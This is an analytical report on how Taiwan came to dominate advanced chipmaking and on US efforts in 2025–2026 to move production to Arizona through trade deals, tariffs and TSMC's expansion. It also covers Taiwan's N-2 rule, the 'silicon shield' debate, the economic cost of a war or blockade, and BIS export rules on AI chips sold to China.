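Much of the early damage to American chipmakers came from Japan, before TSMC existed. Japanese companies undercut American ones in memory chips, and Intel left that business in 1985. In 1986 the American and Japanese governments signed an agreement meant to stop dumping. TSMC opened in 1987 and was still losing money in 1990, so it can have had little effect on the American position at the start of the SIA's capacity figures.

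Foreign subsidies have mattered a good deal since then. The 2020 report estimated that building and running a new factory for ten years cost about 30% more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. It attributed 40% to 70% of the gap to government incentives and most of the rest to labour, utilities and construction. A factory that cost $10 billion in Taiwan would therefore cost $13 billion in the United States, with incentives accounting for $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion of the difference. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) was lobbying Congress for subsidies at the time and had reason to stress their role, but even its low estimate of their share is large.

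Taiwan's government had also paid for the RCA project and put up nearly half of TSMC's first capital. The US government supported its own chip industry too. In 1987, the year TSMC opened, American chipmakers founded a research consortium called Sematech. The Defense Department went on to give it about $100 million a year, more than the Taiwanese government's entire original stake in TSMC. However, the American money funded shared research and equipment rather than a new manufacturer.

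Several Asian countries had costs similar to Taiwan's, so cost alone cannot explain why manufacturing became so concentrated there. Chiang Shang-yi, a former joint chief operating officer of TSMC, gave much of the credit to its working culture in an interview reported by the Taipei Times in 2022. He said that if TSMC called an equipment engineer at two in the morning, the engineer would come in without complaint. He also thought TSMC had avoided the major mistakes that UMC and Intel made.

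Intel planned to produce 10-nanometre chips in about 2016 but did not make them in large numbers until 2019, and in 2020 it announced a delay to the next generation. TSMC had begun volume production of its comparable 7-nanometre process in 2018. Intel had also turned down the chance to make the processor for Apple's first iPhone, because its chief executive, Paul Otellini, expected it to cost more than Apple would pay. Phone processors later brought TSMC huge orders, which helped it fund and practise each new process. Intel's delays largely explain why the United States lost the lead in the most advanced processes, but not the longer fall in the country's share of chipmaking capacity, most of which had already happened.

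American companies' decisions to outsource are the best documented. Texas Instruments announced in 2007 that it would stop developing its own most advanced digital processes and rely on foundries. In 2009, AMD spun off its factories as GlobalFoundries, a company financed by Abu Dhabi. IBM agreed in 2014 to pay GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its loss-making chip business, including its factories. GlobalFoundries abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018, and AMD then moved its leading products to TSMC.

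These choices were voluntary, but subsidies and lower costs in Asia made them more attractive. Every order that moved to Taiwan also gave TSMC more money and experience, and left American factories with less work to spread their costs over. No reliable percentage of the decline can therefore be assigned to each cause. The evidence suggests that outsourcing and cost differences, including subsidies, were the main reasons for the broad decline after 1990, and that Intel's delays were the main reason the most advanced manufacturing moved.

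### Disputes over secrets and patents

Taiwanese companies have not always respected American intellectual property. In 2007 a federal jury in California found that TSMC had misused trade secrets belonging to UniRAM, a small designer of memory circuits, and awarded UniRAM $30.5 million. The case concerned memory designs, not the manufacturing processes on which TSMC's lead depends.

A more serious case involved UMC, which came out of the RCA project. An American grand jury indicted UMC, the Chinese state-run company Fujian Jinhua and three people for stealing secrets from the American memory maker Micron, according to Lawfare's *Justice Department Charges Chinese and Taiwanese Firms for Economic Espionage*. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to a lesser trade-secret charge and paid a $60 million fine. An American judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua in 2024. UMC's plea is the best evidence that a large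 Taiwanese chipmaker took American technology illegally. But the secrets concerned DRAM, which has never been the basis of Taiwan's strength, and were meant to help build a memory industry in China.

GlobalFoundries sued TSMC in the United States and Germany in August 2019, alleging that it had infringed 16 patents. TSMC countersued over 25 of its own. They settled that October, before any court had decided who was right, and licensed their existing patents to each other, along with any they filed in the next ten years. The dispute was about patents, which are public and can be infringed without copying anyone's work.

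TSMC sued China's SMIC in California in 2003, alleging that SMIC had hired more than a hundred TSMC employees and asked some to bring confidential information. SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million. TSMC sued again the next year, saying SMIC had broken the settlement, and a California jury sided with TSMC in November 2009. SMIC then agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC a stake in the company.

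TSMC has made an accusation in the opposite direction to Trump's, against a former executive who now works at Intel. Lo Wei-jen spent 18 years at Intel and then more than 20 at TSMC, according to ChannelNews' *Ex-TSMC Executive’s Homes Raided Amid Trade Secrets Dispute with Intel*. He retired from TSMC in July 2025 and joined Intel that October. TSMC sued him in November. TechNode's *TSMC ex-executive accused of leaking trade secrets after joining Intel* (2025) reported TSMC's allegations that he had accessed sensitive information about its 2-nanometre process and a later one called A14 before he left, and had then broken a non-compete agreement.

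Two days later prosecutors said investigators had raided Lo's homes and seized computers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Taiwan raids former TSMC exec’s home in trade secrets probe* (2025). TSMC also told suppliers not to give Lo confidential information and changed the code names of its advanced projects, according to Taiwanese media reports summarised by TrendForce (2025), a market research firm. Intel denied the accusations. TSMC was still pursuing the civil case in July 2026, and its claims remained unproven.

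Court proceedings have ended for the main defendants in a case linked to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking machines. Chen Li-ming, an engineer, left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. From 2023 to 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for secrets, including details of the etching machines used in 2-nanometre production. They opened files on their work laptops, and he photographed the screens with his phone. Another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's password to get more secrets.

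In April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison and Chen Wei-chieh to six. It sentenced two other engineers to three and two years, and gave an employee of the subsidiary a suspended ten-month sentence. The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), but said it could suspend the fine if the company paid TSMC and the treasury the same amount in total, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). The Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals on 30 July, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

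Chen was trying to help his new employer sell more machines to TSMC, not to help a rival foundry. The judge said his main motive was to improve his own performance at work, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Tokyo Electron said that neither the court nor the company's own investigation had found that it organised the theft.

On 20 July 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted a former TSMC manager over an alleged attempt to take core technology to China. They allege that the Chinese state directed the recruitment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan inducts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*.

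### Which complaints survive

RCA sold Taiwan its process and trained the people who would use it, and Chang left Texas Instruments after his career there had stalled. American companies then chose to hire TSMC. These facts contradict the claim that Taiwan stole the American chip industry. The UniRAM verdict and UMC's guilty plea show wrongdoing, but neither case explains how Taiwan came to make nearly all advanced AI chips.

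The complaint about unfairly low prices is also weak. In the late 1990s Micron accused Taiwanese companies of dumping two kinds of memory chip in the United States. American law allows anti-dumping duties only if the Commerce Department finds dumping and the US International Trade Commission finds that it injured or threatened an American industry. Commerce found dumping, but the commission found no injury in the DRAM case. In the other case, it reversed its original finding of injury after a court sent it back. Neither case concerned the advanced logic chips that Trump wants made in America.

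The milder version of the complaint is right that Taiwan built its industry on American know-how, and Taiwanese engineers who took part say so openly. Much of that know-how came through licences, university degrees and ordinary careers, for which American companies and universities received money or work. Arguably they sold it too cheaply, though RCA could hardly have known in 1976 what its ageing chip-making process would lead to, and Taiwan took most of the risk.

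The strongest complaint is about industrial policy. Taiwan's government spent public money to create a chip manufacturer when private investors would not, and Asian subsidies later helped draw factories away from the United States. Americans who lost manufacturing jobs, or who worry about relying on foreign factories, have reason to object to the result. They have at least as much reason to blame the US government, which for decades gave chip factories less support than Asian governments did, and the American companies that stopped making their own chips.

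## Moving chip production from Taiwan to the United States

The Trump administration is trying to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States by threatening tariffs on imported chips and offering exemptions to companies that build there. TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona. Announced plans would probably give the United States only about a fifth of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips by 2030. Taiwan will also package many of the AI chips made in Arizona for several more years.

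### The targets

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has named most of the targets. In September 2025 he proposed a "50-50 split", under which American factories would make half of the chips used in the United States, the Taipei Times reported. He has also spoken of meeting 40% of national needs before he leaves office, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce head notes China 'isn't even shy' about its goal*. In September 2026 he told CNBC that Taiwan had agreed to make 40% of its chips in the United States, according to *Lutnick*, a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster TaiwanPlus. On 6 December he returned to the target of half of domestic consumption, and said the share had been below 2% when Trump took office (EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand*, 2026). Trump's July prediction of 40% to 60% was about chip manufacturing as a whole.

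These percentages refer to different totals. If the United States used 30% of the world's chips, for example, American factories could meet half of its needs with 15% of world production. Half of all chip manufacturing would be more than three times that amount, and 40% of Taiwan's production would be different from both.

Lutnick's starting figure of 2% is also hard to reconcile with his department's statement that the United States had slightly less than 10% of world wafer production in 2024. He may have meant only advanced chips.

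Taiwan has not publicly accepted any of these targets. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led the tariff talks, said in 2025 that Taiwan had "never made any commitment to a 50-50 split on chips", as quoted by Quartz. In February 2026 she told a Taiwanese broadcaster that moving 40% of the island's chip capacity to the United States was impossible. Kung Ming-hsin, the economy minister, supported this position by pointing out that, in October 2025, TSMC planned six factories in the United States but was building ten in Taiwan, with more to follow.

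### The 2026 trade deal

The United States and Taiwan signed a memorandum on investment and chip tariffs in January 2026 and the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 12 February. The American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart in Washington signed both documents. These offices do the work of embassies because the two governments have no formal diplomatic relations.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's fact sheet on the January deal, *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*, Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production. Taiwan will also provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, which cover loans if borrowers default, so the two sums do not amount to $500 billion of investment. In return, Washington capped its "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods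 at 15%. Under the February agreement, Taiwan is to remove 99% of its tariff barriers against American products, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026).

The fact sheet sets no share of production that must move. It does contain a formula that may explain Lutnick's 40%. A Taiwanese company that builds an American chip factory may import 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying chip tariffs during construction. Once the factory is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. If the factory makes 100,000 wafers a month for American customers, the company can import another 150,000 free of duty:

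100,000 ÷ (100,000 + 150,000) = 40%

A company that imported exactly its duty-free allowance into the United States would manufacture 40% of the chips it sells there domestically. That is much less than 40% of Taiwan's production, because Taiwanese companies also sell to the rest of the world. A company that imported more would owe duty on the excess but would not break any promise.

The deal's legal position is weak. Soon after the February signing, the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's reciprocal tariffs, which the 15% rate was meant to cap. In March, Taiwan's premier, Cho Jung-tai, was still waiting for Washington to explain the agreement's status, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026). Taiwan's legislature must also approve the agreement before it can take effect. In September, TaiwanPlus still described the future of both documents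 as uncertain.

In July, Washington announced tariffs on imports from 60 economies under another legal basis, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair trade practices. The rate for certain Taiwanese goods is 10%, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). That is lower than the deal's ceiling. Taiwanese companies have kept investing, and in September Kung announced plans for a further $20 billion.

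### Chip tariffs under Section 232

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court's decision concerned a different law, so the president still has this power, which is the administration's main means of putting pressure on chipmakers.

Trump has used chip tariffs sparingly so far. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips and the machines that contain them. It covers three tariff subheadings and only logic chips within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). It has seven exceptions, for repairs, research, startups, public bodies, consumer electronics, civil industry and data centres. The exception for American data centres covers most of the AI chips that American companies import.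 The tariff does apply to chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

The tariff could expand to cover chips for data centres, which are currently exempt. The Commerce Department was due to report by 1 July on whether to keep this exception, but had not published anything by late August. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include large technology companies, estimated that removing the exception would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. It also expected companies to cancel, delay or move abroad roughly $450 billion of planned capacity. The association has an incentive to publish a high estimate because its members would pay much of the tariff. But its basic objection is sound, because AI chips come almost entirely from Taiwan. In the short run, a tariff would make American data centres more expensive without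 giving their owners a domestic supplier.

Lutnick said on 2 September that the administration was drafting a broader but "targeted" tariff policy. Companies that produce in the United States would pay no duty, and others should expect to pay, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). In 2025 the administration had proposed a 100% tariff with similar exemptions. TSMC's duty-free allowance saves its customers little for now because few chips are taxed, but it would become valuable if the broader tariff took effect.

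### TSMC's factories in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Phoenix factory in 2020, at a cost of $12 billion. It raised the planned investment to $65 billion, then added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's release *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents the latest $100 billion as a result of the January trade deal, so it probably counts towards the $250 billion that Taiwanese companies promised.

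The total came into dispute on 4 December, when Trump attended the groundbreaking for the fifth factory. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, spoke of an additional $100 billion, and Trump concluded that the total was now $365 billion. When Lutnick said $265 billion on stage, Trump whispered a correction and Lutnick changed his number, according to *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026). TSMC then told Reuters that Wei had meant the increase announced in July and that its official investment was still $265 billion. The White House stood by $365 billion, according to *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (Coglianese, 2026). The company's figure is the better one because TSMC would have to spend the money.

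Job estimates also differ. Wei expected 18,000 new jobs at TSMC, 20,000 indirect jobs and 40,000 in construction. Trump said the project would create 111,000 jobs, 43,000 of them in construction.

The $265 billion is meant to pay for ten chip factories, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). Only one of the factories is in volume production. The dates for the early factories come mainly from TSMC's January 2026 earnings call, as reproduced on the industry forum SemiWiki. EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC's Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026) includes Trump's description of the fifth factory.

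| Plant | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Factory 1 | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Factory 2 | 3 nm | Building finished; volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Factory 3 | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | Under construction |
| Factory 4 | 2 nm and 1.6 nm | TSMC was seeking permits in January 2026 |
| Factory 5 | 1.4 nm, according to Trump | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 |
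| Factory 6 | More advanced than 3 nm | Planned since March 2025 |
| Factories 7–10 | 2 nm or more advanced | Announced in July 2026 |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Under construction; due to open by 2029 |

The first factory already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. TSMC does not disclose each plant's exact output and says only that the site will produce tens of thousands of wafers a month.

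Early results suggest that American workers can make these chips about as well as Taiwanese workers. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American business said the yield in Arizona's trial production was about four percentage points higher than at comparable factories in Taiwan. This was the company's own figure, from before volume production began. But Nvidia and Apple have since placed large orders there.

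Chips cost more to make in the United States than in Taiwan. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. On a $20,000 wafer, that would be an extra $1,000 to $4,000. If the wafer yields thirty good AI dies, each costs $33 to $133 more, which hardly matters for a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The increase matters more for cheap chips and for TSMC, which in 2025 expected its foreign factories to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later.

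The US government has paid part of the cost of TSMC's expansion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 subsidy law through which the company can receive up to $6.6 billion in grants. That is only 2.5% of the $265 billion cost, so orders from American customers and fear of tariffs probably explain more of the expansion than the grants do.

### The steps that still need Taiwan

Most of the capacity for packaging AI chips is in Taiwan. World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* (2026), a summary of a press investigation, notes that even chips made in the United States often must be sent there for packaging. If a blockade closed the island's ports now, the Arizona factory could keep making Blackwell wafers, but American companies would struggle to turn them into finished processors.

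That should change towards the end of the decade. TSMC has started building its own packaging plant in Arizona and plans to open it by 2029, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*. Amkor, an American packaging company that works with TSMC, is building another nearby and hopes to start production in 2028. Intel also packages advanced chips in New Mexico, although designs made for TSMC's packaging method must be changed to use Intel's. The memory would still come mostly from South Korea.

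TSMC's Arizona factories also depend on Taiwan for new technology. TSMC develops its processes in Taiwan and then copies them to other sites. An American factory cut off from the head office could probably keep running its existing process if it had parts and chemicals, but it would have trouble moving to the next one. The planned research centre might reduce this dependence if TSMC gives it important work.

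### How much capacity could be American by 2030

TSMC said on its 2025 earnings calls that Arizona would have about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below once the six factories then planned were complete. Factories 3 to 6 were for those processes. If these four are of similar size, the 30% figure can be used to estimate Arizona's share in 2030.

Call TSMC's total planned capacity at these nodes 100 units, with 70 in Taiwan and 30 in Arizona. Each of the four Arizona factories then has 7.5 units. The first factory took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production, and the second will take closer to five. TSMC began the third in 2025, so it should be running by 2030, and the fourth might be. The fifth, begun this month, probably will not. The Arizona share in 2030 would then be:

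- with one factory open: 7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 70) ≈ 10%
- with two factories open: 15 ÷ (15 + 70) ≈ 18%

Intel makes advanced chips in Arizona and Samsung is building in Texas, which adds to the American total. If TSMC still has 85% to 90% of the world's advanced capacity in 2030, and half of the rest is in the United States, the American share would be between 14% and 23%.

These numbers are rough, and the result would be lower if TSMC expanded faster in Taiwan than it planned in 2025. But they fit reasonably well with the 2024 forecast by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group that the United States would have 28% of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2032. That forecast came before TSMC's last two expansions, but most of the added factories will open too late to change the figure much.

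The prospects are poorer for chip production overall. According to the Taipei Times, Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told Taiwan's Central News Agency that the American share of world capacity might rise from 10% in 2022 to 20% by the end of the decade, and that this would still be less than Taiwan's current share. World Trade Scanner gives a lower figure of 10% in 2030, which would mean that about $200 billion of investment had only kept pace with growth elsewhere.

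On any of these estimates, the United States will miss Trump's target of 40% to 60% of chip manufacturing by January 2029, when his term ends. Lutnick's target of 40% of American needs is more realistic if he means advanced chips and allows a few more years. If American customers bought half of the world's advanced chips, 14% to 23% of advanced capacity would cover 28% to 46% of their purchases.

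Under the ten-factory plan, four more factories of the same size could raise Arizona's capacity to 60 units in the 2030s. If Taiwan stayed at 70, Arizona would have 46% of TSMC's most advanced capacity. If Taiwan doubled to 140, Arizona's share would be 30%, no higher than under the old plan. TSMC's 16 planned or unfinished facilities in Taiwan suggest that capacity there will grow.

### The N-2 rule

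Taiwan's "N-2" rule allows TSMC's factories abroad to use only processes at least two generations older than the newest generation (N) in use in Taiwan. Officials described the rule publicly in late 2025. An earlier version, N-1, had required a gap of one generation. In 2025, Taiwan's legislature also amended the Statute for Industrial Innovation to let ministers refuse investments abroad that would harm national security.

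How much the rule restricts TSMC depends on what counts as a generation. TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025. The 3-nanometre family is one generation behind that and the 5-nanometre family is two behind. The first Arizona factory complies because its 4-nanometre process belongs to the 5-nanometre family.

The second factory is due to make 3-nanometre chips in late 2027. By then TSMC expects to be producing 1.6-nanometre chips in Taiwan with its A16 process. If officials treat A16 as a new generation, 3 nanometres will be two generations behind and the factory can open on time. If they treat A16 as a variety of the 2-nanometre process, the factory would have to wait for the 1.4-nanometre process, which TSMC plans to introduce in 2028.

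The same question affects the third and fourth factories, and therefore the estimate for 2030. On the lenient count, TSMC could make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona from 2028. On the strict count, it would first need to run a successor to the 1.4-nanometre process in Taiwan. That would probably happen after 2030, so Arizona's share of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below could still be zero at the end of the decade. A lenient reading seems more likely, because TSMC has announced its American schedule with the government's knowledge.

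Trump said at the groundbreaking that the fifth factory would be the first to make 1.4-nanometre chips. That would contradict the rule if he meant the first in the world, but he more likely meant the first in the United States.

The rule matters less for AI chips than for phone processors, because phone companies usually buy the newest process first and AI chip designers follow a generation or so later. A factory two generations behind Taiwan can therefore still make some of the leading AI chips. The rule does ensure that the United States cannot replace Taiwan as the maker of the most advanced chips, which is what Taiwan's government wants.

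### Would moving factories weaken the silicon shield?

Taiwanese fears about relocation stem from the idea of a "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularised around 2000. In theory, Taiwan's chip production deters China from attacking, because China's economy uses the chips, and gives the United States a reason to defend Taiwan.

If Washington's support for Taiwan does depend on chips, every factory in Arizona reduces the economic harm the United States would suffer by staying out of a war over the island. The capacity estimates make this a distant danger, though. Until about 2029 the United States will need Taiwan even to finish many of the chips it makes at home, and in 2030 it will probably still get most of its advanced chips from there. But if leaders in Beijing came to believe that American interest was fading, they might take more risks before the factories were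 finished.

Some people doubt that chips ever protected Taiwan. In 1979, eight years before TSMC opened, the US Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supplying the island with defensive arms. In 1996, when China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan, President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. TSMC was then fairly small, and few Americans had heard of it. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than Taiwan's chip industry. It rests on nationalism and the authority of the Communist Party, which may matter more to Chinese leaders than any economic loss.

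American export controls have further weakened the shield's power to deter China. China can no longer buy the best AI chips that TSMC makes, so it would lose less if the factories were destroyed. It might even gain, because its American rivals would lose their supply. But it would still be hurt, because it buys large numbers of ordinary chips from Taiwan. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argued in a 2021 article, "Broken Nest", that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. The proposal is based on the assumptions that the existing shield is too weak and that China might see the factories as a prize.

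The American government argues the opposite, that sharing production would make Taiwan safer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Washington's ambition for a 50-50 semiconductor deal with Taiwan*, it says the United States could defend the island better if critical parts were not stuck there. This is sensible up to a point, because a country that runs out of chips early in a war will find it hard to replace missiles and drones, and might face pressure at home to settle quickly.

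Investment could also win Taiwan political support in the United States. Thousands of TSMC jobs give Arizona politicians a reason to care about the company, and President Lai presented the February agreement as five historic breakthroughs in a press conference published by Taiwan's Office of the President (2026). Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, the largest maker of Nvidia's AI servers, told the September trade show that companies should learn to "make with Taiwan, not in Taiwan", according to AsiaOne. But a politician can value a local factory without wanting to fight for Taiwan. TSMC had already promised $165 billion when Trump described arms sales to the island as a negotiating chip with China in May 2026, so the promise had not secured firm support.

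Judging by history, chips seem to be a secondary reason for American support of Taiwan and to do little to restrain Beijing. If so, moving production on the planned scale would have little effect on Taiwan's security before 2030. This judgement is less certain for the United States than for China, because AI has made American companies far more dependent on Taiwan than they were in 1996.

### What a war or blockade would cost

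Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, in its first year. It put the loss at 40% of output for Taiwan, 16.7% for China and 6.7% for the United States. It estimated that a blockade without a war would cost about 5% of world output. The Rhodium Group, an American research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting sanctions or wider effects. The Institute for Economics and Peace put the cost of a blockade's first year at $2.7 trillion.

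The estimates differ so much mainly because they include different losses. Bloomberg's war scenario includes lost trade and financial panic as well as missing chips. All three estimates predate most of the boom in AI investment, so they probably understate what the United States would lose today.

As a share of output, China's loss in the Bloomberg scenario is two and a half times that of the United States, and much of it would come from lost trade with rich countries. The prospect of losing that trade would still deter China if chip factories moved to Arizona. The threat of sanctions may therefore protect Taiwan more than its chips do, provided Beijing believes other countries would carry out the threat.

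The figures also give a rough estimate of whether American factories are worth their extra cost as insurance against war. A loss of 6.7% in a $30 trillion economy is about $2 trillion. If production in Arizona reduced that loss by a tenth, it would save $200 billion. At a 1% chance of war each year, that protection is worth $2 billion a year, and at 5% it is worth $10 billion. Making 100,000 wafers a month in Arizona at an extra $2,000 each would cost $2.4 billion a year. On these assumptions, the protection is worth more than the extra cost if the yearly risk of war is above about 1.2%. The one-tenth reduction is a guess, and it would be close to zero without packaging in the United States.

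### Evidence that would settle the argument about the shield

The records that would best show how Chinese leaders weigh the risks of attacking Taiwan are secret, but China's behaviour gives some clues. Its largest military exercises around Taiwan in recent years followed political events: a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, in August 2022, and Lai's inauguration in May 2024. The 2022 exercises began two months before the United States restricted China's access to AI chips. This timing supports the view that politics matters more to Beijing than chips, but an exercise does China far less harm than an invasion would, and leaders might think about chips only when considering an invasion.

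American commitment to Taiwan is easier to observe. If relocation weakens it, arms sales, naval patrols and support in Congress should decline as chip factories and packaging plants open in Arizona. Support should fall most among politicians who have justified defending Taiwan by citing its chips. If relocation makes Taiwan a more valued partner, support should hold steady or grow, most clearly in states with Taiwanese factories. A change of president or a trade deal with China could produce either result by itself, so comparing members of Congress from different states would be more informative than tracking national policy.

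Researchers could also run a survey experiment now, telling some Americans that Arizona will soon make a large share of the country's advanced chips, telling others nothing, and asking both groups whether the United States should defend Taiwan. The results would not predict what a president would do in a crisis, but a large difference between the groups would give Taiwan good reason to keep the N-2 rule.

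## What the American rules now require

Two rules that BIS issued in 2026 cover most of what Chinese companies can get from American chip designers. The 15 January rule lets exporters apply, with some chance of success, to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The 19 November rule requires a licence when a data centre outside China supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A rule from January 2025, which BIS tightened in November, covers chips that Chinese companies design themselves and ask foreign foundries to make.

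### Which chips qualify for sale to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for China with case-by-case review for chips that fall below two limits. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be less than 21,000, and its total memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with its memory, must be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit partly makes up for TPP not measuring memory.

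| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 × 8 ≈ 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No |

The MI325X qualifies by a margin of less than 1%. BIS names it and the H200 as examples of chips that qualify, so the agency presumably chose the limits to fit them. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is far over both limits, and license applications for it still face a presumption of denial.

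BIS and the other reviewing agencies consider licence applications for chips below the limits but can still refuse them. Debate over such sales continues in Washington. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

The new policy also depends on where the buyer will use the chips. If Alibaba, which is headquartered in Hangzhou, wants H200s for a data centre in China, BIS reviews the application case by case, but it presumes denial if the chips are for a subsidiary in Singapore. The change does not benefit buyers in the other D:5 countries, such as Russia.

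One sentence in BIS's introduction to the rule confusingly describes a presumption of denial for companies headquartered in D:5 countries, "including" their operations elsewhere. Read literally, it would apply the presumption to nearly every Chinese buyer and undo the reform. The regulation itself is clearer, giving case-by-case review to end users located in China or Macau and applying the presumption of denial to "all other applications".

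### What the exporter must certify

The applicant must first show that exports to China will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States, allowing for normal lead times. This covers orders for all of the applicant's advanced chips, not only the model it wants to export, so a sale of H200s to China could fail the test by delaying an American order for B200s. Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds supply, so the condition is hard to meet if BIS enforces it strictly.

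The applicant must also certify that the exports will not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise be used to make similar or more advanced chips for American users. TSMC makes both the H200 and the B200 with 5-nanometre-family processes, so capacity used for one could often be used for the other. BIS gives no method for deciding who would "otherwise" have had that capacity.

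Several conditions concern the customer. The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users, or be used for work on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No organisation on the Entity List may take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. BIS has suspended a rule that would have extended the list to companies owned by listed organisations. The exporter must describe how the building that will house the chips is secured and how the recipient checks its own customers.

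If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It must also verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will share the weights of a model trained on the chips with anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. These obligations continue long after the sale, and an American exporter will often have to rely largely on a Chinese data centre's word. BIS promises to check the certifications "routinely", using methods it thinks appropriate.

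Finally, an independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered and do the testing in the United States, and have no financial stake in the sale. It checks that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connections to other chips do not exceed the figures in the application. The exporter must explain any change in specifications since the model's launch, which makes it harder to ship an improved version under an old name. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

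### The cap of half of American sales

BIS also caps the total TPP of each model exported to China and Macau at 50% of the total TPP of that model shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The American total covers shipments from the model's commercial launch to the date of the application.

Suppose Nvidia has sold one million H200s to American customers for use at home:

- American total: 1,000,000 × 15,832 = 15.832 billion TPP
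- limit for China: 50% of that, or 7.916 billion TPP
- chips: 7.916 billion ÷ 15,832 = 500,000

If China had already received 300,000 of these chips, a new licence could cover 200,000 more. Sales to Europe or the Gulf would not raise the limit, and neither would chips that an American company installed in a data centre abroad.

In its introduction, BIS expresses the cap in units of the product instead of TPP, as does the law firm Pillsbury. For a model with a single specification, the two methods give the same answer because the TPP per chip cancels out. They could differ if a manufacturer sold faster and slower versions as one product.

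The cap is cumulative, so it never falls, and China could receive its whole allowance in one year even if the American sales took place over three. It also rules out new models made only for China. Nvidia used to design weaker chips, such as the H20, for Chinese customers. A new chip of this kind that was powerful enough to come under the rule would have no American sales, so its cap, which is half of those sales, would be zero. According to BIS's summary, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, but the regulation contains no such cut-off date.

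It is less clear who has to count exports against the cap. The cap covers everything exported to China, not just the applicant's own shipments, so a company that builds servers with H200s would need sales figures from Nvidia, and perhaps from rival server makers, to prove that its order fits under the cap.

### The 25% charge and the detour through America

President Trump announced in December 2025 that the US government would take 25% of H200 sales to China. The January rule does not impose this charge, which comes from the Section 232 chip tariff he imposed in the same week. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the charge as a duty when the chips enter the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff and the new licensing policy were introduced in parallel.

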